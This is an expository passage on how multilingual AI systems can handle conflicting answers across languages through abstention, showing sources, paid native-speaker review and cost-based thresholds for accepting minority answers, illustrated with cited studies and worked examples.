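Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest treating expected agreement as a warning. If a model predicts that other models will all give the same answer to a question it cannot check, the system could search for a source or decline to answer. In Liu's results, the rules based on voters' predictions were slightly less accurate than a majority vote, but their estimates of how likely an answer was to be right had 21% to 32% less error. Such estimates could also help a system decide when to decline to answer, even if they do not help it choose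 an answer.

A system that abstains too readily would be of little use. In Diskind and colleagues' experiment, a model's direct answers in two languages agreed only about half the time, so a system that answered only when all its languages agreed would have left roughly half or more of those questions unanswered.

### Showing the disagreement

A system can report competing answers instead of withholding an answer. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, asked models for recommendations and opinions in English, Chinese and Japanese, translated the replies into English, and combined them. When a user wanted singers to follow, models prompted only in English named mostly Americans, such as Taylor Swift, while the combined list also included Jay Chou and Faye Wong. Human evaluators found that models invented fewer Chinese names when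 prompted in Chinese than when prompted in English to act as a Chinese speaker. In early trials, changing only the language did not widen the range of answers, so each prompt also told the model which language its character spoke.

Wang and colleagues suggest three ways to combine the replies: printing them all, summarising them, or picking one at random. Only printing them all is sure to keep a minority answer. This suits questions with many good answers, such as a request for a list of singers, but someone who needs an ambulance in Tokyo should not have to choose between 112, 119 and 911.

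For a disputed fact, the system should show where each answer came from. For example, it could report that a page by a Santali writer gives "three days" and that no source supports "overnight". This would be much more useful than reporting that seven languages give "overnight" and one gives "three days", which would mislead a reader almost as much as the vote did. The system would need a search tool, because a model that answers from memory usually cannot identify the page an answer came from. It would also need explicit instructions to mention conflicts between documents, since the models that Östling and Kurfalı tested almost never did so unprompted.

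Displaying disagreement can also make a false claim look credible. If a page lists the Korean belief that sleeping with a fan on can be fatal beside a medical explanation of why it is false, some readers may think the question is unsettled.

### Review by speakers of the language

People who speak the language can settle some disputes that no calculation can, but the main objection is cost. Arora and colleagues paid $2 for each long answer in Kirundi. At that rate, the 5,000 checked answers that Agarwal and colleagues' method requires would cost $10,000 for one language, though short answers should be cheaper. A developer could spend less by sending reviewers only the cases in which a local answer lost to one shared by several languages. Three opinions on each of 1,000 such cases would cost $6,000, and the results would also provide the track record needed to set reliability weights.

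Reviewers have to be accurate, because most lone answers are probably wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lone answers are correct, and a reviewer accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. The reviewer will accept 95 correct answers and 90 incorrect ones. If the system keeps an answer only when two such reviewers independently accept it, about 90 correct answers and nine incorrect ones remain.

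Real reviewers are less independent than this, since neighbours may share a mistaken belief. They also often disagree about ordinary life, as BLEnD's annotators did, partly because many questions have several good answers. Reviewers are most useful for questions about what people in their community do or say, and less useful for judging whether a shorter soak would be safe.

Human readers notice things that automatic filters miss, as Kenneth Wehr did with the Greenlandic Wikipedia. A reviewer can also say when the community does not want a correct answer published, which no measure of accuracy would reveal.

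### What each error costs

Every one of these rules still needs a threshold for accepting a minority answer. Let *q* be the probability that the minority answer is right, and suppose that otherwise its rival is right. Let *F* be the cost of giving the minority answer when it is false, and *L* the cost of losing it when it is true. Giving the minority answer has the lower expected cost when (1 − *q*)*F* is less than *qL*, which means when

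$$q > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

Suppose the question is whether a regional stew contains dill or fennel. Either mistake would spoil one dinner, so the two are equally bad and the threshold is 50%. The local source contradicted by eleven weak sources had a 68% chance of being right, which is above that threshold.

Suppose the same source gives a higher dose of a child's medicine than the other eleven do. If a false high dose is 50 times as harmful as missing a true one, the threshold is 98%, and the local answer falls below it. But the lower dose has only a 32% chance of being right, so the system should give neither and send the parent to a pharmacist.

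For the yam recipe, wrongly rejecting the lone answer does more harm than wrongly accepting it, the reverse of the medicine example. Soaking the yam for three days when one night would do wastes two days, while soaking it overnight when it needs three days makes people ill. If illness is 50 times as bad as the delay, "three days" is the better choice whenever it has more than about a 2% chance of being right. A developer who gave lone answers only a 10% chance of being right should still choose it over "overnight".

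A developer's incentives may lead it to set *F* too high and *L* too low. Users can trace a false answer to the company and complain, but they seldom find out about a true answer that a filter removed. Reviewers from the community could help to correct this, because they know what eating the yam too soon does to a person.
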